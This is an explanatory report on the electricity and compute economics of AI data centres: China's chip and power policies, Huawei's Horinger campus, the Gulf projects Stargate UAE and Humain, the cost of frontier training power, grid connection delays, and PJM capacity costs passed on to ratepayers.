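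China also regulates which chips companies can buy. In 2025 regulators told large platforms to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia makes for China, and late that year the government reportedly ordered data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion* describes a five-year plan, announced in June 2026, to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres with at least 80% domestic hardware. Enki AI is a market-research site, and the spending figure needs confirmation from a stronger source. Global Times, a state newspaper, reports only that China is considering a multi-trillion-yuan programme for six kinds of network, including computing.

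### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

Chinese chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work, so the rules raise costs for companies that would rather buy from Nvidia. Local governments cover part of the extra cost. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half if they used Chinese chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained to regulators about the higher cost of running these chips. Tom's Hardware's *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces* also describes steep discounts in several western provinces. By October 2026 data centres that chose Chinese chips could also get lower taxes and cheaper water, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026).

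The Financial Times reported that Chinese chips use 30–50% more electricity than the H20 for the same output. With electricity at half price, a data centre using Chinese chips would pay 65–75% as much for power as one running H20s at full price. The saving helps cover the cost of moving software to a different chip.

Electricity in western China is cheap even before discounts. China Mobile pays about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, and a local official in Horinger puts the price there at 0.36 yuan (5 US cents), compared with 0.76–0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai. Some of the places offering discounts can hardly afford them. Guizhou has high local debt, and researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* doubt that data centres create many jobs for the regions that host them.

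### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to a November 2026 study by Ben Cottier listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI worked mainly from satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI counted and measured the site's cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and from that the site's power capacity. It estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings. The site's substation can deliver 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the estimate looks about right. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, allowing for the delay between sale and installation.

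The images also help show when a building starts operating, because spinning fans leave coloured streaks in them and water vapour rises from cooling towers. In March 2026, Building 4's cooling towers were in place but gave off no vapour, and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI counted it as operational only in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

The first building started in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third that August. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. About 105,000 Ascend 910C chips provide most of that computing capacity. A fourth building should bring the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028.

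The $6.4 billion cost estimate is less reliable than the rest. It works out at $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for a site in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia chips, so it probably comes from a rule of thumb. Huawei may pay much less because it makes its own chips.

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, while Colossus 2 has fourteen times as much as Horinger, so comparing the two sites also overstates how far behind China is. China's compute seems to be more scattered, which is a disadvantage especially in frontier training.

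### Platform spending

Chinese platforms spend far less than their American counterparts. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five American hyperscalers will spend $764 billion in 2026 and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance will spend $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to one. The gap between the two countries is smaller than this ratio because the Chinese total leaves out Huawei, the state carriers and local governments. At roughly the growth rates Heffernan gives, 80% a year for Chinese spending and 76% for American, the ratio shrinks by only about 2% a year.

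More money alone would not solve the problem, because Chinese platforms cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips and Huawei cannot make enough of its own.

### Why abundant electricity has not been enough

China has plenty of power for data centres. Inner Mongolia alone has 117 gigawatts of wind capacity and about 130 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants, and investors have committed to some 15 gigawatts of computing around the city of Ulanqab. A new data centre takes 12–18 months to build in China, compared with 18–24 in the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

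The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 24 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. The United States therefore has 2.3 times China's capacity, but it has about seven times China's AI compute. Some of the difference between these ratios may be due to ordinary servers, which take up part of the capacity in both countries, but much of it must come from the AI chips.

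China could make up for inefficient chips with more electricity if it had enough chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while Nvidia's GB200 provides about 1,200. To match Colossus 2 with the type of hardware it uses at Horinger, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, a sixth of what investors have promised for Ulanqab. It would also need around 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, fourteen times as many as it has at Horinger.

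Huawei is particularly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 gives Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's output of computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

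DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, faces the same shortage. It is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt, and plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's figures for the same chip at Horinger suggest that these would need about 280 megawatts and provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce, according to TechNode (2026). DeepSeek intends to use the installed chips for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them.

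Cheap electricity also saves little compared with the cost of the hardware. At a PUE of 1.2 and an average load of 70%, Horinger would use about 1.25 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $63 million. A further 50% discount would save Huawei about $31 million a year, or 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the site's cost.

Many AI chips in Chinese computing centres stand idle. Tencent estimated their average use at below 30%, ABC Color reports. Yet rental prices are rising. Idle chips and rising prices can coexist because a developer that wants 50,000 linked chips of one kind has little use for a few thousand in each of many local centres. Beijing's approval rule for large projects may reduce such waste in future, but it cannot link existing centres.

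American export policy could change the balance faster than new power plants could. The US government relaxed part of that policy in January 2026. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### Who pays and who decides in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and richest emirate, invests its oil wealth in AI through several linked bodies. Mubadala, a sovereign fund (a state-owned investment company), has about $385 billion in assets of all kinds. MGX, a newer fund focused on AI, was an early investor in Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*. G42 develops AI and builds data centres at home. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the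 president's brother, controls G42 and chairs MGX. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42.

G42's largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near the city of Abu Dhabi, with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that should cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it, Oracle and OpenAI are to operate it, and Nvidia is to supply the chips. Epoch AI expects G42 to own the chips and OpenAI to use them (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*).

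State-backed companies also plan the electricity supply. Two of them have raised $6.1 billion for a solar and battery plant that can deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027. Two others are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) argues that this coordination is harder for competitors to copy than cheap energy. An American developer may wait years for a grid connection, while in Abu Dhabi the same small group of state bodies plans the power plants, the power lines and much of the demand.

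The US government decides how many advanced chips the UAE gets. In exchange for access to them, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The Emirati ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and not hedging, as Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports. By doing so, the UAE has given up much of its bargaining power, because it would have few other suppliers if the US stopped issuing export licences.

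Licences could also limit how fast the project grows. Epoch AI interprets reported export agreements as allowing G42 or Oracle to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At 1.7 kilowatts of IT power per chip, a year's allowance would use 170 megawatts, so reaching the full gigawatt would take almost six years. Epoch AI nevertheless expects Stargate UAE to reach one gigawatt by January 2028, which would require either larger licences or chips that each draw far more power.

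Similarly, Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, the Public Investment Fund, created an AI company called Humain in May 2025. Nvidia agreed to help Humain build up to 500 megawatts of computing over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Those chips need only about 30 megawatts in total, at the same 1.7 kilowatts each. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

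### Capacity on paper and in operation

| Project | Operating in late 2026 | Planned | Main investor | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 351 MW by early 2028 | Huawei | Huawei |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | None yet | About 1,000 MW | DeepSeek | Huawei, for the first part |
| Stargate UAE | None in November; 200 MW due in December | 1,000 MW by 2028 | G42 | Nvidia |
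| Rest of the UAE campus | None | Up to 4,000 MW | Not settled | Not settled |
| Humain's plan with Nvidia | Unclear | Up to 500 MW by about 2030 | Saudi sovereign fund | Nvidia |

The figure of zero for Stargate UAE is an estimate. Epoch AI's latest sharp satellite image of the site dates from November 2025. Epoch bases its estimated opening date of December 2026 partly on progress at a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, and that building is over a year late. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Greg Jasmin of Khazna Data Centers, the G42 affiliate building the campus, said in August that the first two buildings, of 100 megawatts each, were enclosed and that customers would get them this year.

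Data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 340 megawatts. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much, and the whole campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the country now consumes.

### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

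The war does not seem to have delayed the first 200 megawatts. Jasmin says much of the equipment had already reached the site before the fighting, though he has an interest in reassuring customers. The war has affected the later phases more. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them said it would probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and facilities inside mountains for military data. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

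Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy in one attack, but each would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Splitting up the chips would also make them less suitable for large training runs, though it would affect inference much less, and inference may be the campus's main purpose. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced AI models.

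## How large the electricity bill of frontier training is

A one-gigawatt data centre, the size planned for Stargate UAE, would use about $590 million of electricity a year at American prices, roughly 7% of the cost of owning and running the site. The electricity for a single training run costs far less, perhaps $30 million. Companies still spend heavily to get power sooner, because they earn nothing from chips they cannot run.

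### The bill for a one-gigawatt site

The yearly bill is the product of five numbers:

annual bill = IT power × PUE × utilisation × 8,760 hours × price

Utilisation is the facility's average draw as a share of its maximum, and a year has 8,760 hours. For a typical site owned by an American hyperscaler, Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.14, a utilisation of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83.40 per megawatt-hour:

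1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 h ≈ 7.1 million MWh

7.1 million MWh × $83.40 ≈ $590 million

A million megawatt-hours is a terawatt-hour (TWh), so the site uses 7.1 TWh a year.

These inputs are averages, so a real site may differ. The price is the average that industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, weighted by the number of data-centre projects there. It covers all the charges on a bill, including demand charges. The PUE is lower than the 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI uses to rank the largest sites. Those are peak values, reached on the hottest days, when cooling takes the most power.

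Epoch AI estimates that the site costs $8.5 billion a year in total, mostly for servers and networking. The table shows how electricity's share changes with the lifetime of the chips and the price of power.

| Assumption | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's standard case | $590 million | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Hardware lasts three years | $590 million | $13 billion | 4.5% |
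| Hardware lasts seven years | $590 million | $7 billion | 8.4% |
| Electricity at half the price | $300 million | $8.2 billion | 3.6% |
| Electricity at twice the price | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |

How long the chips stay useful affects an owner's costs much more than the price of power does. If the hardware lasts only three years, costs rise by $4.5 billion a year, over seven times the whole electricity bill. Moving the site to a place with Inner Mongolia's price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would save about $240 million, less than 3% of the total. Electricity would make up half of the site's costs only at about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, 13 times the assumed price.

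### The bill for one training run

The largest training runs of 2025 drew 100–150 megawatts each, and some lasted more than 100 days, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were at the top of this range. The company trained them on at least 100,000 H100 chips in a Memphis data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts. GPT-4 had needed only 22 megawatts in early 2023.

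Suppose a run draws 150 megawatts at the meter, day and night, for 100 days:

150 MW × 2,400 h = 360,000 MWh, or 360 GWh

360,000 MWh × $83.40 ≈ $30 million

The metered electricity already includes cooling, so this calculation needs no adjustment for power usage effectiveness (PUE). It also needs no adjustment for utilisation, because it treats the draw as constant. If the average draw were 71% of the peak, the bill would fall to $21 million. An average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky, so 360 gigawatt-hours would supply about 34,000 homes for a year.

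Using the chips and buildings for those 100 days would cost much more than the electricity. In Epoch AI's model, a site of this size costs a little over $300 million for 100 days, and electricity is about a tenth of that. The share is higher than 7% because the chips run continuously during training.

Future runs will have larger bills. EPRI projected that the biggest would draw 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. A 100-day run at one gigawatt would use 2.4 TWh and cost about $200 million. EPRI assumed that each year the computing in the largest run would grow 4.2-fold and hardware would become 33–52% more efficient, so the energy per run would roughly triple. Spreading a run over more days lowers its peak power but not its total energy use. EPRI also doubted that runs could get much longer, because a developer that trains for many months may fall behind its competitors.

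So far the public record shows slower growth. Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates in *Frontier training power draw* and finds that the largest known run in August 2026 drew just over 100 megawatts on average, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. That is growth of about 65% a year, while EPRI found that peak power had more than doubled annually. The record probably misses the largest recent runs, because developers disclose so little about them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 or more chips, which would need at least 170 megawatts of IT power at the 1.7 kilowatts per chip used earlier.

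### Research and serving users

A frontier developer's electricity bill is many times larger than the bill for its final training runs. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily in 2025, it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts. If that includes cooling, and Epoch AI's figures for utilisation and electricity price apply, OpenAI's computing used about 7.8 TWh that year, at a cost of $650 million. OpenAI pays for this electricity mainly through its rent, and it would make up about 4% of that rent.

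Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute that year. If final training runs still took a tenth of the rest, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, those runs used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute and about $32 million of electricity, close to the cost of the hypothetical run above.

Final training runs may account for a slightly higher share of the electricity than of the spending, which is what Denain and Wu measured. Researchers' chips spend more time idle, waiting for the next experiment or recovering from failed jobs, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power.

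### An earlier estimate of the cost of a model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. This share is not directly comparable with the 7% for a data centre, because the development cost includes researchers' and engineers' pay and company shares, which made up 29–49% of the total. The only staff costs in Epoch AI's data-centre model are for the people who run the site.

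A separate calculation excluded the cost of researchers and averaged the remaining costs over a larger group of models. Chips accounted for 44% of the total, the rest of the servers for 29% and the links between servers for 17%, leaving about 10% for energy.

The two methods also count hardware costs differently. Cottier and colleagues counted only the value the chips lost while developers were using them for each model. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but they estimated that its final training run cost $40 million, including energy, because OpenAI could keep using the chips afterwards. In their formula, a full year of use costs 32% of the hardware's starting value. Epoch AI's model uses 24% a year, which covers a return for investors as well as the loss in value, and then adds the costs of the building, land, maintenance and taxes.

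Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the computing for a model, including experiments, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Denain and Wu's figures imply a ratio of about ten for OpenAI in 2024, at least in spending. The range of 1.2 to 4 may have been right for GPT-3, but it would be a poor guide to a frontier developer now. More experiments would raise energy's share of the total cost somewhat, because researchers' pay would be a smaller part of it.

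### Why a small bill can hold up a large project

A finished one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $22 million a day before it uses any electricity, and the electricity adds $1.6 million a day. If the chips are installed but the power supply is delayed, the owner loses as much in four weeks as it would pay for a year of electricity.

Even buyers who urgently need power can rarely pay more to be connected to the grid sooner, as they could in most markets. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) explains that grid operators mostly handle requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place in the queue. The price of electricity can therefore stay low while the wait for a connection grows.

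In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's June 2026 financial model for the Carnegie Endowment, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less than that. Losing the usual state tax breaks would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. They conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the American price of power to open a year sooner. The United States is near the top of their ranking of places to build, but one more year of delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

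A rough check with Epoch AI's inputs suggests that delay and doubled electricity prices are closer in cost than this implies. For 100 megawatts of IT power, doubling the price adds $59 million a year. Over 15 years, those payments have a present value of about $450 million at a 10% discount rate, or $540 million at 7%. Still, a year's delay probably hurts a frontier developer more than the model shows, because the developer may also lose customers to a rival that got its power on time.

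Data-centre operators seem to have similar priorities. In a European survey, 49% named the wait for a grid connection as a factor in choosing a site and 22% named the cost of electricity, according to TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. The survey comes from AVK, which sells power equipment and benefits when companies worry about the grid.

### Can companies pay to get round the shortage?

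Epoch AI thinks AI companies can mostly get the power they need. Its December 2025 newsletter on the subject, listed in *AI energy use*, is subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky's main reason is that power costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even at a much higher price.

A company that needs power quickly can build its own gas plant. When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the usual price of an on-site plant at $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If the owner recovers 13% of that each year, the rate Epoch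 AI uses for buildings, a plant serving one gigawatt costs $650 million a year before fuel. That is more than the entire grid bill but only about 8% of the site's total cost.

Holbrook and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, argue that AI companies should pay this without hesitation. They estimate that a gigawatt of compute can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to models, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. This is very optimistic for a whole company, since much of its compute goes to research and brings in no revenue directly. But their argument holds without that estimate, because OpenAI paid its cloud companies about $13 billion per gigawatt in 2025, and the plant costs less than five months of that rent.

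Data centres could also get around the shortage by using less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of data centres if the centres cut their yearly use by 0.25%, at peak times. For a site that normally runs at full power, that is about 22 hours of lost work a year. The owner of a one-gigawatt site would lose some $20 million of chip time, a small price for connecting years earlier. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it. Grid operators' rules also give them little credit for offering to cut their use.

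The growth of the largest sites supports Epoch AI's view. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, despite the queues. Holbrook and colleagues also count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, with about 20 of those gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. In September, OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas, with no grid connection and over five hundred gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together the engines can supply at least 2.1 gigawatts, which presumably leaves enough for cooling and to cover engine breakdowns.

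Anthropic's behaviour also fits the argument. In July 2025 the company warned that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and that the country's energy system was not ready. It has since said it will invest $3.4 billion in on-site gas generators, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. At the SemiAnalysis price, that investment would supply about 0.7 gigawatts.

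That article's headline is misleading. The tenfold gap is between two annual growth rates since 2000, which the insurance broker Howden calculated as 19% for data centres' demand and 2% for the grid. Data centres made up only about 5% of the grid in 2025, so 19% growth adds about 1% to total demand each year, half of what the grid adds. The country as a whole is nowhere near a tenfold shortage of electricity, but the problem is that new data centres need a lot of it in a few places, and AI sites are growing much faster than 19% a year.

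The evidence on delays is nevertheless strong. The median American power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. In Texas, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were seeking connections in October 2025, on a grid whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Many of those projects are speculative, but they delay the serious ones. In AVK's survey, large European sites waited an average of 6.1 years.

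On-site plants also face delays. Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 gigawatts of American IT capacity to be running on such plants by the end of 2026, a small fraction of the orders. An air permit can take a year or more, and a late pipeline has held up a 1.3-gigawatt Oracle site in New Mexico. Skilled workers are scarce and suppliers want large deposits. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that satellite images show many gas projects at data centres are still at an early stage. It adds that sudden swings in an AI site's demand strain on-site gas plants, so many will need batteries as well.

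Epoch AI is right that few AI companies will abandon a project because electricity is too expensive. The evidence from 2026 suggests that spending more shortens the wait for power, but companies still have to wait. The largest developers can pay for turbines and deposits years ahead, so a power shortage probably hurts their smaller competitors more. It could still slow the largest developers if orders for turbines and engines keep growing faster than factories can fill them.

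### Total electricity use

The world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026) puts their share of the world's electricity at about 1.5%. The imaginary 360-gigawatt-hour training run would account for less than a thousandth of the data centres' total.

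At Epoch AI's American price, 485 TWh would cost about $40 billion. Companies invested $565 billion in data centres the same year.

AI's share of the electricity is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including cooling. At 71% utilisation, they would use 187 TWh a year. The real figure for 2025 must be lower, because manufacturers sold many of those chips during the year and some were not yet running when it ended.

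In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. By November its projection under governments' stated policies was 1,000 TWh, and AI sites accounted for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Reaching 1,000 TWh would require growth of about 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

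That is low compared with AI companies' plans, partly because the IEA expects shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to persist. It also expects that some planned data centres will never open. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, the planned data centres would together need far more power than the local grids can support at peak. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

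## Who pays the electricity bill

AI companies pay for the electricity their data centres use, but their demand also raises the price that other customers pay. In the largest American power market, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, an independent monitor estimates this effect at $29.4 billion over four years. A federal law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 requires data centres to pay for the plants and wires that utilities add to serve them, but it will probably recover little of the $29.4 billion.

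### From the developer to the power plant

When OpenAI rents chips from Oracle, part of the rent covers electricity. Oracle passes this money to the utility, or to a landlord first if it leases the building. The utility keeps some of it for its wires, and the rest goes to power plants. In Georgia the main utility owns many of the plants, and a state regulator sets prices that cover its costs plus a profit. In Maryland and Ohio, separate companies own the plants and sell their power in a market that a regional grid operator runs.

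Contracts determine who bears a rise in electricity prices. A cloud company that has agreed to rent out chips at a fixed hourly rate absorbs the increase until the contract ends, while a data-centre landlord usually charges its tenant the actual cost of the electricity.

A large customer's bill has four main parts, and each can affect other ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices.

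| Part of the bill | What it pays for | What the data centre pays | What other ratepayers may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The kilowatt-hours used | All that it uses | Higher market prices when demand brings costlier plants into use |
| Capacity | Keeping plants available for the busiest hours | A share based on its own draw in those hours | A higher price for their own share |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines | A share of the network, and sometimes its own connection | Part of any new line that officials think benefits everyone |
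| Local wires | Substations and lines near the site | Usually most of the equipment added for it | What is still owed if it leaves early |

Utilities use formulas to divide shared costs among groups of customers. The AI Now Institute's *Protect Ratepayers from Subsidizing the Costs of Data Centers* objects that some formulas favour data centres by dividing costs according to peak demand. Suppose a town's households use 100 megawatts on average but 200 on a hot evening, and a data centre draws a steady 100. A formula based on the peak charges the households two-thirds of the shared costs, although they use only half the electricity. That seems fair for an old line that the utility built to meet the summer peak, but much less so for a new line needed only because of the data centre.

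Data centres pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do, partly for this reason and partly because they take power at high voltage and so need fewer local wires. Many contracts are secret, so it is hard to check whether a particular data centre pays enough. In NPR's *AI data centers* (2026), Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative says that confidentiality agreements make a single national figure impossible.

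### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. PJM also runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, in addition to what they earn by selling electricity.

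Put simply, PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June, adds a safety margin, and accepts power plants' offers, cheapest first, until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, set by the most expensive offer needed. Electricity suppliers then pay that price for their customers' share of the peak and recover the money through bills.

One new customer can raise everyone else's electricity bill. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts of capacity, and the last plant it needs offers capacity at $100 per megawatt per day. Every plant receives that price, so customers pay $10,000 a day in total. A data centre then adds 5 megawatts of demand, and the only plant left offers capacity at $200. The data centre pays the full $1,000 a day for its 5 megawatts, but the other customers' bill doubles to $20,000 for the same 100 megawatts. The extra $10,000 goes to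 the owners of plants that the region was already using.

PJM's actual price rose much more than this. The prices in the table come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and the last column gives the monitor's estimates.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Amount due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
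| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

At $325 a day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year, up from $10,600 at the 2024 price. A one-gigawatt AI site that draws 1,140 megawatts with cooling would pay about $135 million a year for capacity instead of $12 million. Factories face the same increase. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

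The last three prices would have been higher without a cap that PJM agreed on with the states' governors and federal regulators. In PJM's simulation of the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price reached $554.72 and the total cost was $29.7 billion, according to Phillips in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, a personal newsletter.

So far, high prices have attracted few of the new power plants that should follow and bring prices down. The July auction secured 138,318 megawatts, but only 525 of them came from new plants and upgrades, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. New Jersey's investigators blame uncertainty about how many data centres will open and about PJM's rules, which may soon change. An investor who builds a gas plant for demand that never arrives could lose a lot of money. The price cap may also discourage investors, though it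 spares customers higher payments that would have gone mostly to existing plants.

### Where the $29 billion comes from

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to the cost of each auction. It removes existing and expected data centres from the demand forecast, recalculates the auction's cost, and subtracts the result from the actual total. For the July 2026 auction, the total drops from $16.4 billion to $10.1 billion. Over four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total, or 46%, to data centres, according to Utility Dive.

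Most of this is for data centres that did not exist when the auctions took place. Utility Dive reports that they accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction. An unbuilt data centre pays no electricity bill, so if it never opens, other customers will have paid more to prepare for it and gained only some spare capacity.

Customers pay the $29 billion month by month from June 2025 to May 2029, and only 18 of those 48 months had passed by the end of November 2026. NPR describes it as a cost of roughly the past two years, but that period matches the auctions, which took place between July 2024 and July 2026.

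The $29.4 billion includes what data centres pay for their own capacity, and businesses pay a large part of the rest, so it is not simply a transfer from households to technology companies. PJM (2026) adds that the auction total overstates customers' costs, because some suppliers own plants or have fixed-price contracts that protect them from the auction price. A utility that owns plants pays more for the capacity it buys in the auction but also earns more for the capacity it sells there.

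Virginia has far more data centres than Maryland, but its customers are partly protected because its main utility, Dominion Energy, owns many of its power plants. Maryland's customers have less protection because their suppliers buy most of their power from others. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's ratepayers, has complained that "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland."

The monitor's estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that the same plants would have made the same offers without the data centres, but some might have closed, in which case the estimate is too high. The price cap pushes the estimate down by limiting how far data centres can raise the price. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, is also an advocate in the policy debate, as he wants data centres to have a separate auction. His calculation is still the best available, and its main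 conclusion follows from how the auction works, because a small increase in demand raises the price sharply for everyone when supply is tight.

### What it costs a household

NPR cites an estimate that Maryland customers pay $168 to $216 more a year, primarily because of data centres. This looks a little high for capacity alone. Capacity for a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would cost about $356 a year at the latest price, up from $32 at the 2024 price. If data centres cause 38% of that cost, as the monitor estimates for the July auction, their share is about $135.

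Transmission costs may explain some of the difference. Maryland's ratepayer advocate says that PJM's rules assign the state $2 billion of the cost of building lines needed because of data centres. In a May 2026 complaint to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, the office estimated that this would add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years.

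Other factors also push prices up. Lucy Qiu of the University of Maryland told NPR that fuel costs matter a great deal, and that storms would have forced utilities to replace some substations and lines anyway. US electricity cost over 6% more per kilowatt-hour in late 2026 than a year earlier and 39% more than five years earlier, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Data centres cannot explain most of the five-year rise, because PJM's capacity price only jumped in June 2025 and much of the country has no capacity market.

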